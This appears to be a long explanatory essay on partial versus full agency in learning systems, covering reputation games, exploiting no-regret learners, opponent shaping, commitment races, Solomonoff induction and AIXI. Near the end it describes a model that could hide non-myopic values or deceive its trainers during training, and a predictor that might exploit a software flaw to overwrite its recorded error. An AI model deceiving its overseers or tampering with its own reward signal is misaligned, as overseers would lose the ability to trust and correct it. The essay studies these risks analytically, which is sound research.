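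*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof for the case where each opponent plays once and sees all earlier moves. In Conitzer's game, suppose the column players initially think there is a one in a thousand chance that the row player is committed to D, and suppose she always plays D. A column player chooses L only if he thinks D is at most 50% likely. When she then plays D, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that she is committed. Starting from one in a thousand, that probability can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so at most nine column players ever choose L.

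She can therefore guarantee herself 2 in all but nine rounds, and no equilibrium can give her less than this. Even if those nine rounds all come first, her discounted average is at least 1.83 with a discount factor of 0.99 and at least 1.98 with a factor of 0.999. She only has to convince her opponents that she will play D next time, not that she is committed to it. A later extension covers mixed strategies. If the opponents also think it possible that she is committed to playing D 51% of the time, she can get close to 2.49 if she is patient enough.

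The theorem depends on opponents who care only about their own round. A long-lived opponent might suspect that she will play D only until he gives the response she wants, and then act against him. She cannot disprove this by playing D, because he has never given that response. Wolitzky cites a result for two equally patient players who each get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, where each has some chance of being committed to B. Even though they want the same outcome, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing, provided they are patient enough and the chance of commitment is small enough.

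Reputations also may not last. If the opponents see only noisy evidence of what the long-lived player does, then, under some further conditions, she eventually loses her reputation in every equilibrium. Once they are nearly certain how she will behave, an occasional lapse does her little harm, so she keeps lapsing, and the lapses eventually destroy her reputation. An agent trained on whole histories has the same reason to build a reputation and then exploit it, as the row player did when she played D nine times and then U.

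### Playing against learners

Many learning programs don't reason about the other player. They just keep their regret low, where regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. A learner has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much another player, whom they call the optimizer, can earn against such a learner. Let V be the commitment payoff and T the number of rounds. They prove that for any ε > 0 the optimizer can guarantee a total of at least

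(V − ε)T − o(T),

where o(T) is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with T. The theorem requires that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions matches or beats whatever the optimizer does.

The optimizer only has to shift her mixture slightly to make the response she wants strictly better for the learner than any other. Suppose the row player in Conitzer's game plays D 55% of the time for a million rounds. R then earns the learner 0.1 more per round than L. If the learner's total regret is at most 1,000, it can play L in at most 10,000 rounds on average. The row player earns 2 less in each of those rounds, which lowers her overall average by 0.02, so she still averages at least 2.43. If she played D 51% of the time, she would earn more whenever the learner chose R, but R would earn the learner only 0.02 more than L, so it could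 choose L in 50,000 rounds. Her guarantee would then fall to 2.39.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the optimizer can't earn more than V per round in the long run if any one of these conditions holds:

- the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount;
- the learner has only two actions;
- the learner has no swap regret, which means that it could not have done much better by replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it played that action.

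Outside these cases, the optimizer can sometimes do better than the commitment payoff. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below, shown here with one payoff set to 0.1 for illustration. The optimizer picks the row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The most the optimizer can get by committing to a strategy is 0. If she plays Bottom more than half the time, a learner that knows this responds with Middle, and she loses 2. If she plays it half the time or less, she gets at most 0 on average, whichever column the learner plays.

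Suppose instead that the learner picks whichever column would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, Left's total for the learner rises to 50, Right's stays at 0 and Middle's falls to −500. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Middle is now the best response, but its total takes all 500 rounds to get back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each of them. Her average over the 1,000 rounds is about 0.9.

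The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single column would have earned it more, so it has almost no regret. Its swap regret is large, though, because playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it 450. The simple rule in this example doesn't always keep regret low, as matching pennies showed, but Deng and colleagues' proof also covers standard no-regret methods that choose actions at random, favouring those with the best record. A trained agent can therefore exploit both a learner's expectations and how it forms them.

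These results do not extend directly to a universe with many learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than her commitment payoff. The paper proves a weaker guarantee, based on the worst case for the optimizer when the learners' responses are correlated.

Even when a profitable commitment exists, it can be hard to find. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game where an optimizer can find the best commitment in a reasonable number of rounds against no-swap-regret learners, but needs exponentially many rounds in the number of actions against some other no-regret learners. Shah's trainer would do this search in discarded simulations, so the finished agent would spend no rounds on it.

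### Experiments with opponent shaping

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* is close to a small working version of Shah's procedure. Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another player learns. Lu and colleagues trained an agent over an opponent's whole course of learning rather than over a single game.

Their method, M-FOS, turns an inner game, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, into a meta-game in which each step is a complete episode of the inner game. The agent observes both players' current policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode, while the opponent updates its policy by its usual learning rule. In the simple matrix games this continues for 100 updates. The trainer then adds up the agent's rewards, improves the agent's rule for choosing policies, resets the opponent, and starts again.

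The exploited opponent was usually the stop-gradient learner described earlier, a naive learner that improves its policy after each episode as if the other player's policy would stay the same. An earlier method, LOLA, accounted for the opponent's next learning step, but it required the opponent's learning rule and looked only a short way ahead. M-FOS treats the opponent as a black box and learns from the total reward.

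In each round of Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Naive learners playing each other typically end up both defecting. Against a naive learner, M-FOS learned extortion, a type of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. Extortion ties the two players' rewards together so that the opponent gains by cooperating but the extortioner gains more.

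For example, suppose the extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after any round where the opponent cooperated, and defects after any round where it defected. If the opponent always cooperates, it averages about −1.57 and the extortioner averages about −0.71. If the opponent always defects, both average −2. An opponent that improves its own reward therefore learns to cooperate, even though the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times the opponent's. Harsher versions bring the extortioner close to −0.5 and leave the opponent barely above −2.

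Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS exploited naive learners nearly optimally and also learned to exploit LOLA. Their larger test was the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a 3×3 grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. If both take every coin they can, each averages 0 points. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which uses M-FOS as a case study, reports that M-FOS led a naive partner towards cooperation in this game.

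*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) builds on a simpler form of the same framework and explains that M-FOS learns to shape because the agent can observe the results of the other player's learning. The experiments thus support Shah's claim under conditions much like his, since the opponent learns inside the simulation, its learning rule stays the same from run to run, and the trainer can restart it. They provide little evidence about opponents that recognise an attempt to shape them. Lu and colleagues note that an opponent could, in principle, resist extortion by punishing the extortioner if it knew that the extortioner can also change its policy.

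*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that training an M-FOS agent against naive learners commonly led to exploitation, whereas training two M-FOS agents against each other led to reciprocity. Lu and colleagues explain that two M-FOS agents are themselves independent learners in another general-sum game, which can have several Nash equilibria. Which equilibrium they reach depends heavily on where they start. To get good results, Lu and colleagues first paired each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

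### Two outside optimizers

Shah required all other agents to be inside the universe, where they can still make commitments. For example, a carmaker might predict how the trained agent plays chicken and then decide what kind of driver to build. If the agent would swerve for a driver that cannot swerve, the carmaker builds one that always goes straight, and the agent gets −1. If the agent would go straight anyway, the carmaker does better to build a driver that swerves, and the agent gets +1. The training procedure selects the second policy because the carmaker's prediction and its effects are part of the history that the trainer scores.

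This changes if the carmaker also has an outside search. Suppose each player in Conitzer's game has a trainer outside the universe, and each trainer takes the other player's current policy as given. The row player's trainer moves towards U and the column player's towards L, so the players reach the Nash equilibrium and earn 1 each. In chicken, this method might never settle. If both drivers start by swerving and both trainers respond simultaneously, both drivers go straight and crash. Both then swerve again, and the cycle repeats forever.

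The row player's trainer would prefer to fix the even mix first and let the other trainer respond with R, but this leaves the column player with only ½. His trainer could instead commit to L without looking at her policy. Her best response would then be U, which gives him 1, so he gains by not being a good predictor. Similarly, in chicken each trainer wants to be the one who commits to going straight, and if both do so, both drivers lose 100.

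Both searches take place outside the universe, where clock time doesn't apply, so "first" can only mean that one search takes the other's result as an input. If each trainer tries to simulate the other's search in full, the simulation must contain a simulation of his own search, and so on without end. Lu and colleagues mention a similar regress for methods in which each player calculates how the other will learn. M-FOS avoids this regress by having both sides learn by trial and error instead of calculating, but that again leaves open which equilibrium they will reach.

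Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the same danger for consequentialists in general, meaning agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone has maliciously arranged its options, so it gives in whenever giving in has the best expected consequences. Others therefore gain by committing before it does, and it has the same reason to commit first, so everyone wants to commit as early as possible. Commitments made too early can lead to disaster. Kokotajlo presented these as strong claims that he held only weakly, but a year later he added that he considered the problem one of the most important things to think about.

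One suggested remedy is to settle on a commitment before modelling the other side, so that nothing the other side does can influence it. This was the central idea of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the more modest claim that the proposed method can keep a slight conflict between the two sides' commitments from growing into a disaster.

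Chicken shows how a measured response might do this. Suppose Alice swerves if Bob's policy is to swerve, and goes straight 1% of the time if his policy is always to go straight. Bob then averages −0.01 by going straight and 0 by swerving, so he has a reason to swerve. If he goes straight anyway, Alice averages −1.99, which is worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving but far better than a certain crash. Alice still has to decide what counts as a fair outcome, and Bob may disagree. If his trainer commits without taking her response into account, her policy leaves her worse off than always swerving would and doesn't deter him.

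Each trainer could also submit a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither trainer would gain by replacing only their own program. In the prisoner's dilemma, both trainers can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both trainers then get −1. A trainer who submits anything else faces a defector and gets −2 at best, so neither has a reason to change.

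This makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which equilibrium is chosen. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and other equilibria favour one side. The cooperative program is also fragile, because two trainers who write it with different spacing will defect against each other. The trainers would first have to agree on a program, and each might try to commit to the version that suits him best.

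A safe Pareto improvement is more modest. It changes what happens in some outcomes so that, however the players would have behaved originally, nobody ends up worse off and somebody may end up better off. For example, two trainers might arrange that whenever both drivers would have gone straight, the cars brake late and each driver loses 2 instead of 100. If each driver independently goes straight 1% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, each driver's average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0002.

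The change is safe only if the drivers keep behaving as though a crash still meant a loss of 100. If they adapt to the smaller loss, each goes straight half the time in the new mixed equilibrium, and their average loss rises to 0.5. Each trainer would need some assurance that the other will not retrain his driver after the change. The change also only reduces the loss when neither driver swerves, so the original contest over who swerves remains.

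## Why can a learner inside the universe not do the same?

Unlike Shah's trainer, a learning process inside the universe cannot restart the universe's history. Shah thought a more basic obstacle was that there is no "True Embedded Learning Process". He argued that an environment can diagonalize against any such process by computing what it will do and making that the wrong thing to do. Every embedded learner is therefore "misspecified" in some way when judged by utility over universe-histories, and Shah thought partial agency was the result.

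### A machine built against the learner

Suppose a gambling machine has two levers, one of which pays 1 in each round. A learner pulls whichever lever has paid more in total so far, and pulls the left one when the totals are equal. The machine contains a copy of the learner's program. Before each round it runs the copy on the record of play and puts the money behind the other lever. The learner pulls left in the first round and gets nothing, which leaves the totals equal, so it keeps pulling left and getting nothing forever. A player who alternates between the levers, starting with the right, wins every round. When the totals are equal, the copy picks left, so right pays. After that win the copy picks right, so left pays, and the totals are equal again.

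Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use this construction to prove that no computable, deterministic policy learns to act well in every computable environment. Their standard is lenient, since the learner may keep making mistakes forever as long as its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. But on the machine, the shortfall is 1 in every round. Their proof leaves open whether a randomized policy could meet the standard.

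In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proves a similar result for programs that predict a sequence of zeros and ones. A generator runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of its prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. Guessing randomly helps the predictor only a little, because the generator can output whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance. The generator is only a fixed amount longer than the predictor and needs little extra computing time. A rival inside the universe would therefore need barely more resources than the learner it is trying to defeat.

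Legg also shows that a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must itself be roughly n bits long, and that predictors of about that length exist. Larger predictors can thus learn more sequences, but none can learn all of them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used the same kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's formal theory of induction. As Sterkenburg (2026) presents it in *Solomonoff Induction*, Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern.

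The argument works only because the machine's copy stays the same when the player changes. If the machine instead ran a copy of whoever was playing, Shah's trainer could search every deterministic policy and find that each scores 0. If the machine knew only the player's probabilities and put the money behind the less likely lever, the best policy would be to toss a fair coin, which wins half the time, and a learner inside the universe can do that too. The outside procedure does better than the learner only if something in the universe targets that particular learner and keeps targeting it after the trainer has replaced it with another agent.

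Diagonalization also gives each learner its own bad universe, but this is no evidence that the actual universe is one of them. It doesn't explain why learners become partial agents, either. For instance, the learner at the machine doesn't fail because it is myopic, since a player who cared only about the present round could win it by pulling the other lever. Shah needed another reason why learners tend to miss their own influence in particular.

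### Data points smaller than histories

His reason was that learning algorithms train an agent on data points as if each were an independent sample from the same source, like repeated throws of one die. Since a data point cannot be a whole universe-history, the training leaves out whatever connects one point to the next.

In the first of Shah's three cases, supervised learning, a program learns from questions paired with correct answers, and each pair is a data point. If the program's answer to one question could change the next pair, training would not teach it to use that influence. In the second case, reinforcement learning, the data point is an episode, and training ignores the effect of one episode on later ones, as in the example of the gardener who never prunes.

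The third case is a game against an opponent who cannot read the agent's source code. The data point is the transcript of one game, so training cannot account for the opponent changing his policy in response, and it treats a repeated game as a series of separate ones. In Conitzer's game, for example, U earns 1 more than D whatever the column player does. Training on separate transcripts therefore moves the row player towards U, even if the column player would have switched to R after seeing enough of D. Shah added that the details depend on the setup.

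Demski had described the supervised case at the level of a neural network in *Partial Agency*. Suppose some patterns in the network reduce accuracy on one question to make the next one easy. Training weakens those patterns for the error on the first question. When the network gets the next question right, training strengthens the patterns that produced the correct answer, which may not be the ones that made the question easy. Manipulation can survive if the same patterns both make the question easy and answer it, but Demski thought this situation was fragile.

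Experiments by Krueger and colleagues support the view that the training method matters as well as the data. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with ample capacity and experience. In their forecasting test, where the data were not independent, the incentive to manipulate was present but ordinary training kept it hidden.

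### The parasite argument

Demski at first accepted Shah's account, then decided that independence was "a red herring". His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes it as Bayesian prediction that considers all computable hypotheses and gives them a universal prior. The exact version admits a somewhat wider class. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for the next observation based on all earlier ones, so the method does not assume that observations are independent.

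Each hypothesis starts with a weight, which is larger for shorter programs. The published forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, the method multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A forecast's loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If one hypothesis loses one more bit than another, the ratio of its weight to the other's halves.

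Suppose a forecaster of this kind publishes a probability each day that a fair coin will land heads, and then forecasts an eight-sided die. If the published probability of heads is above 90%, a bystander loads the die so that it shows 1. Consider two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Forecast of heads | Average loss on the coin (bits) | Loss on the loaded die (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | 93.3% | 2 | 0 |
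| Parasite | 50% | 1 | 0 |

An honest forecaster would lose 4 bits a day, 1 on the coin and 3 on an ordinary die. A forecaster who always followed the manipulator would lose 2 bits a day. But the parasite also predicts the loaded die, and it does better than the manipulator as long as the manipulator controls the published forecast. Solomonoff induction gives the manipulator no credit for making the die predictable.

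If the manipulator starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 over the parasite, an extra bit of loss per day typically halves those odds daily. After ten days they are 1,000 to 1,024, so the manipulator's lead is gone. Its influence ends earlier, after seven days, when the odds are about 8 to 1. The published forecast of heads then falls to about 88%, and the bystander stops loading the die. The forecaster goes back to losing about 4 bits a day.

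This happens despite Solomonoff induction's strong guarantee about total loss. Sterkenburg shows that, on every possible sequence, a Bayesian mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's initial weight. If the two hypotheses hold nearly all the initial weight, the forecaster's total loss never exceeds the parasite's by more than about 10 bits. But the guarantee compares forecasts only on the sequence that actually occurred, not on the sequences that other forecasts would have brought about. The forecaster can therefore satisfy it while losing 2 bits a day more than it would by continuing to manipulate the die.

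Solomonoff induction scores a hypothesis without regard to how much it influenced the published forecast. Demski contrasted this with reinforcement learning, which has to keep track of the action the agent actually took.

Shah replied that his main claim was that any embedded learning algorithm leaves out something the idealized one can identify. He had said only that the assumption of independence is often the reason. Solomonoff induction fits the main claim, since it leaves out the effect of its forecasts on the data. But it is a counterexample to the simpler idea that a learner able to model every dependence between observations will also learn to exploit its own influence on them.

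### Crediting actions without a simulator

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski looked for the source of partial agency in how learners turn feedback into improvements. An offline learner can optimize a function that scores whole policies, as Shah's trainer does. An online learner has no such function because it has to improve while it acts, so its total reward comes from a succession of different policies. It may take a critical action at time 12 and see the payoff at time 32, after nineteen other actions.

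One solution is a model of how actions lead to rewards. In Demski's example, a company with falling profits usually knows whether sales have dropped or costs have risen, which products have quality problems, and whether a recession is to blame, so it doesn't have to guess whom to fire.

Demski pointed out that even "model-free" reinforcement learning, which learns which actions to take without predicting their consequences, often works in a simulated environment, where the learner can try each policy many times. From his point of view this is "100% cheating", since the simulator is a very good model. Model-free methods also typically divide experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and assume that what happens in one does not affect the rewards in another, but an animal cannot divide up its life this way.

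Demski thought prediction escapes the problem. A forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance and then sees rain knows that a higher number would have been better. But a gardener who harvests 40 baskets can't tell which of his actions helped, what he would have harvested had he acted differently, or even whether 40 is a good result. Demski called this difference the "gradient gap". He suggested that a learner can close it only by working on two levels, first learning to predict its reward and then using changes in that prediction to judge its actions. If the gardener expects a total of 40 baskets before he prunes and 44 afterwards, he can credit the pruning at once.

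Evolution seems to do without the second level, because reproductive success directly changes how common each genome is. A commenter asked why a learner with a good reward signal couldn't do the same. Demski answered that evolution compares many genomes side by side in each generation, whereas a single agent sees only the result of the action it took. It needs a model to learn what the other actions would have led to.

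The commenter then proposed REINFORCE as a learner with only one level. Demski objected that REINFORCE is properly defined only for episodes, because it waits until an episode ends to credit the actions in it, so an agent whose episode never ends never learns. The commenter suggested a variant that updates whenever a reward arrives and credits every earlier action, giving less credit to those further back. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the action at time 12 would get about 12% of the credit for a payoff at time 32.

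Demski first regarded the declining credit as a crude model that assumes rewards come from recent actions. He changed his mind because, although the variant will sometimes punish actions that merely preceded unavoidable bad luck and reward actions that merely preceded good luck, these errors should cancel out over time. He concluded that the declining credit is better understood as a discount factor, which sets how much weight the system gives to later rewards. If so, REINFORCE is a plausible counterexample to his claim that learning to act requires two levels.

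It is a weaker counterexample to the claim that learners are partial agents. The declining credit limits foresight, just as any discount factor does. The errors also cancel only if the learner repeatedly encounters similar situations, and Demski suspected that REINFORCE needs this assumption. The real universe may eventually return to similar states, but he thought this would take too long to help a learner.

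### Can any learning system reach full agency?

Demski conjectured that no learning system eventually reaches full agency, meaning that none takes every Pareto improvement among its own decisions. He compared a learner's hypotheses to competing agents, which the designer of a training procedure tries to give incentives that lead to the behaviour she wants. Economists who design incentives for people often prove that they can't get everything they want, and Demski expected something similar here.

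He later sketched an argument for the conjecture in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. If learning to act always requires a model, and having a model always leads to some kind of myopia, then no way of learning produces full agency. He didn't claim to believe this with high probability, and the exchange about REINFORCE weakened the first premise.

Demski also gave a reason to doubt the conjecture. Many systems that can modify themselves will make their decisions more consistent, because an agent whose later choices undo its earlier ones can gain by binding its later choices. If systems that start anywhere near full agency tend to move towards it this way, it shouldn't be so hard to give a learner incentives that bring it close enough for this to happen.

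The conjecture is too vague to prove or refute, because Demski did not define what it would mean to learn every Pareto improvement. A result about repeated choices gives a precise version of a similar claim. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that regret, as usually defined, holds the environment's reactions fixed. It compares a player's losses with what she would have lost if she had made other moves while the environment still reacted to her actual ones, which is impossible. Their alternative, policy regret, lets the environment react to the other moves. The gardener who never prunes has no ordinary regret, because skipping the pruning always saves a basket when last season's choice is held fixed, but his policy regret is 4 baskets a season.

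Arora and colleagues prove that for every player there is an environment in which her policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In this environment, one first move, which the player makes with some positive probability, causes her to lose 1 in every later round whatever she does. If she opens with any other move, she loses nothing. Shah's trainer would discover this by running the universe once with each first move. A learner inside the universe can't, because it makes its first move only once and can't change it after seeing the result.

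This is strong support for the conjecture if a full agent has to succeed in every possible environment. It is weaker support if the environment forgives early mistakes, because Arora and colleagues also prove a positive result for environments that react only to the current action and the last m. Their method keeps to one action for a batch of τ rounds, treats the average loss as the result of a single trial, and then chooses again. If the learner's ordinary regret after J trials is at most R(J), and τ is greater than m, its policy regret over T rounds, compared with any constant action, is at most

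τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

In the orchard, a gardener who prunes for ten seasons in a row gives up ten baskets and gains five in each of the last nine seasons, for a net gain of 35. Pruning therefore looks better than not pruning, even though he judges each ten-season batch only by its own harvest. The five baskets from his tenth pruning are still counted in the next batch.

Longer batches capture more of the learner's influence but leave fewer trials. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, R(J) is √J, and the environment's memory covers one earlier action. Over a million rounds, batches of 100 give a bound of 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. A single batch of a million rounds would include every effect, as Shah's whole histories do, but the learner would never get a second trial, so the bound would be worthless.

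Evan Hubinger, whose notion of myopia had prompted *Partial Agency*, doubted that learners favour partial agents. He thought partial agency was a mathematically strange thing to compute, so in many learning setups the programs closer to full agency would be simpler, and learning processes that favour simplicity would select them. He expected this of Solomonoff induction in particular. Demski agreed about simplicity but replied that what happens in the limit is a separate question. In the example of the coin and the die, each bit cut from the manipulator's program doubles its initial odds, which keeps it ahead for about one more day. A program 1,000 bits shorter would lead for about 1,000 days and then fall behind.

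This reply covers only programs that lose accuracy by manipulating. Hubinger had also pointed out that a full agent can behave as if it were myopic, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceiving its trainers. Such an agent loses no accuracy during training, so no parasite overtakes it.

Ofer, the commenter who had proposed evolutionary algorithms as a source of non-myopic agents, imagined a population of models that answer the same series of questions. The first question is pure guesswork, but models with a high value of some parameter answer it in a way that makes the second question easier. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, would not push the parameter up. Ofer argued that evolution would, because the models with high values would do better on the second question. Demski replied that every model in the population gets the easier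 question, so the ones that made it easier gain no advantage. In November 2019 Ofer accepted this and withdrew the argument.

Ofer's mistake helps explain why Krueger and colleagues did find that population-based training produced cooperators. Each of their agents acted in its own copy of the environment, so an agent that invested in the future received the benefit itself. Their remedy, context swapping, deliberately creates the conditions in which parasites win.

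### Is belief-updating a kind of partial agency?

Demski's essay treated belief as a natural example of partial agency, because we change our beliefs to match the world and not the reverse. Shah disagreed, arguing that optimizing in both directions would mean minimizing the gap between beliefs and reality, which nobody wants. He thought people want accurate beliefs because these help them achieve other things, so he expected the distinction between instrumental and final goals to explain more than the one between partial and full agency.

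Suppose a shipowner believes that his hull leaks and finds that it doesn't. He could make his belief true by drilling a hole. Shah's explanation of why he doesn't is clearly right, since the owner wanted to know about leaks to keep the ship afloat.

Demski agreed that accurate beliefs are instrumental but thought one still has to explain how the subgoal works and whether "optimization" is the right word for something that moves in only one direction. In machine learning, designers make accurate prediction the entire goal of training. An inspector trained only to be right about leaks has no interest in keeping the ship afloat, so Shah's explanation gives him no reason to leave the drill alone. If he does leave it alone, the reason must be how his training assigns credit.

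Demski was less sure that full agents need partial agents inside them. He had suggested that even an ideal agent must use one-directional optimization for its beliefs, but then noticed that his own model of full agency, an updateless agent, never revises its prior. He concluded only that agents closer to full agency often want to use more partial processes for some subtasks.

### Would a capable reasoner stay partial?

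Shah expected a capable model to reason its way towards full agency if it is really trying to maximize some simple function of universe-histories. This argument applies to systems that already have a far-reaching goal but fail to pursue it through every channel. A model whose goal concerns only its present answer has no reason to care what else it might achieve over the history of the universe.

Demski replied with an example from evolution, where an organism succeeds by reproducing more than its rivals rather than as much as possible. Suppose a population has 50 carriers of a gene and 50 others, and each would normally leave two offspring. If the gene reduces its carriers' offspring to 1.5 each and everyone else's to 1, the next generation has 75 carriers and 50 others. The gene's share has risen from 50% to 60%, but the population is 125 instead of the 200 it would otherwise have been.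 Selection improves each gene's standing relative to the existing population, regardless of the gene's effect on the population as a whole.

He admitted that an intelligent organism such as a human can change the rules. He claimed only that trainers can create incentives for partial agency "if the rules of the game remain intact", and Shah agreed. But Shah suspected that every kind of partial agency one could train for would handicap a powerful system too much. He also thought the attempt might fail altogether if powerful systems are built by training a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.

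Wei Dai described one way the rules might break. A model trained to predict correct answers might learn the goal of minimizing the error value recorded in the computer's memory. While the model is weak, it can only do this by answering well. Once it understands the computer, it might find an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the record. It would then be optimizing the world to match its answers. Because this could happen within a single question, Demski accepted that myopia alone does not keep belief-updating one-directional. Hubinger thought a model was unlikely to learn this goal, because even representing it would require a complicated picture of the model's own hardware.

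Demski acknowledged in the essay that his argument about parasites does not rule out mesa-optimizers. Parasitic patterns in a network benefit from a manipulation they did nothing to cause. If a single structure both plans and exploits the manipulation, few other patterns will contain the information needed to share the benefit, so training keeps strengthening the planner. The planner might also give short-sighted answers throughout training while holding less short-sighted values that those answers would not reveal.

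## How close can learners inside the universe come?

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, is the standard ideal of an agent that learns within a single history. It has unlimited computing power and considers every computable environment, so comparing it with Shah's agent shows how much an agent loses just by having to learn from inside the universe.

### AIXI and the outside procedure

Let h be the history so far, and let ν(e | h, a) be the probability, in environment ν, that the agent perceives e after taking action a. Each percept e includes a reward r(e). As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe it, AIXI predicts with a weighted average of environments,

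ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a).

The initial weight of ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Bayes' rule then updates the weights, as in Solomonoff induction. AIXI values a history at

V(h) = maxₐ Σ ξ(e | h, a) [r(e) + γV(hae)],

where the sum runs over possible percepts, γ is a discount factor and hae is the history one step later. It takes an action that reaches this maximum.

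Because V appears on both sides, the plan accounts for all later steps and what AIXI will have learned by then. Suppose pruning uses up one basket, and the gardener thinks it has a 10% chance of bringing five baskets next season. Pruning once has an expected value of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 baskets. But if it works, he can gain four baskets from each of N later prunings, which adds 0.4N to the expected value. Ignoring discounting, the experiment is worthwhile if N is at least 2.

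| | Shah's procedure | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Histories | As many as the trainer needs | One |
| Source of knowledge | A perfect simulator | A prior, which observations correct |
| Method | Search over whole policies | Planning one action at a time |
| What the environment can respond to | The agent's actions and its policy | The agent's actions only |

The gardener pays for his experiment with fruit, whereas Shah's trainer would run it in a simulation and throw the result away.

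The last row matters most for Shah's claims about prediction. In AIXI's hypotheses, a box's contents can depend on earlier events, and a payment can depend on the present action, but neither can depend on how likely the agent was to choose that action. AIXI can still handle some predictors. It doesn't randomize, so an accurate predictor's forecast always matches what it does. If Newcomb's problem comes up repeatedly and AIXI tries both choices, the payments will fit a simple environment that pays $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. AIXI can then learn to take one box.

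Updating also doesn't harm AIXI by its own standards, because none of the environments it considers responds to what it would have done after percepts that never arrive. AIXI differs from an updateless agent only in universes outside that class, such as one with the virus blackmailer.

AIXI is thus as far-sighted as its discount factor allows. But it needs computations that no machine can carry out and a class of hypotheses that includes the true environment.

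### What ordinary learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what practical learning methods do when the environment responds to the policy. Its example is a self-driving car that chooses each morning between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, careful driving would probably be better. But once drivers know that a type of car is always careful, they cut it off more often, and its journeys take longer.

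Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners such as Q-learning, which come to favour the action with the highest estimated future reward. Their central concept, ratifiability, comes from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the environment is responding to that policy. For a single repeated decision, this means F(θ′, θ) is never larger than F(θ, θ), so a ratifiable policy is the counterpart of a performatively stable model.

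A value-based learner can provably converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that it eventually almost always takes an action with the highest estimated value and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If it converged to a policy under which some other action earned more, its estimates would eventually show this, and it would move away from that policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take only the opaque box, it earns 10 but would earn 15 by taking both, so the policy isn't ratifiable. If its policy is to take both, it earns 5 and would earn nothing by taking only the opaque box. A learner that converges therefore ends up taking both boxes and earning 5 instead of 10.

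Sometimes the best policy is ratifiable but the learner can't reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and survives if Death goes to the other city. Death predicts the traveller's policy and picks each city with the same probability as the traveller does. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. But many learners are "ε-greedy", meaning they take their favourite action except in a small share of rounds, when they experiment. Such a learner never mixes evenly, so it can't converge to any policy if it keeps experimenting.

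Bell and colleagues had more success with softmax learners, which choose an action more often the higher its estimate. They changed the problem so that going to Aleppo brings 5 even if Death is there, while surviving brings 10. The traveller should then choose Aleppo two thirds of the time. The softmax learners reliably found this mixture if their randomness faded slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also designed a problem with three actions, where the only ratifiable policy is again an even mix. Softmax learners that get close to this policy tend to move away from it, and their policies almost surely never converge.

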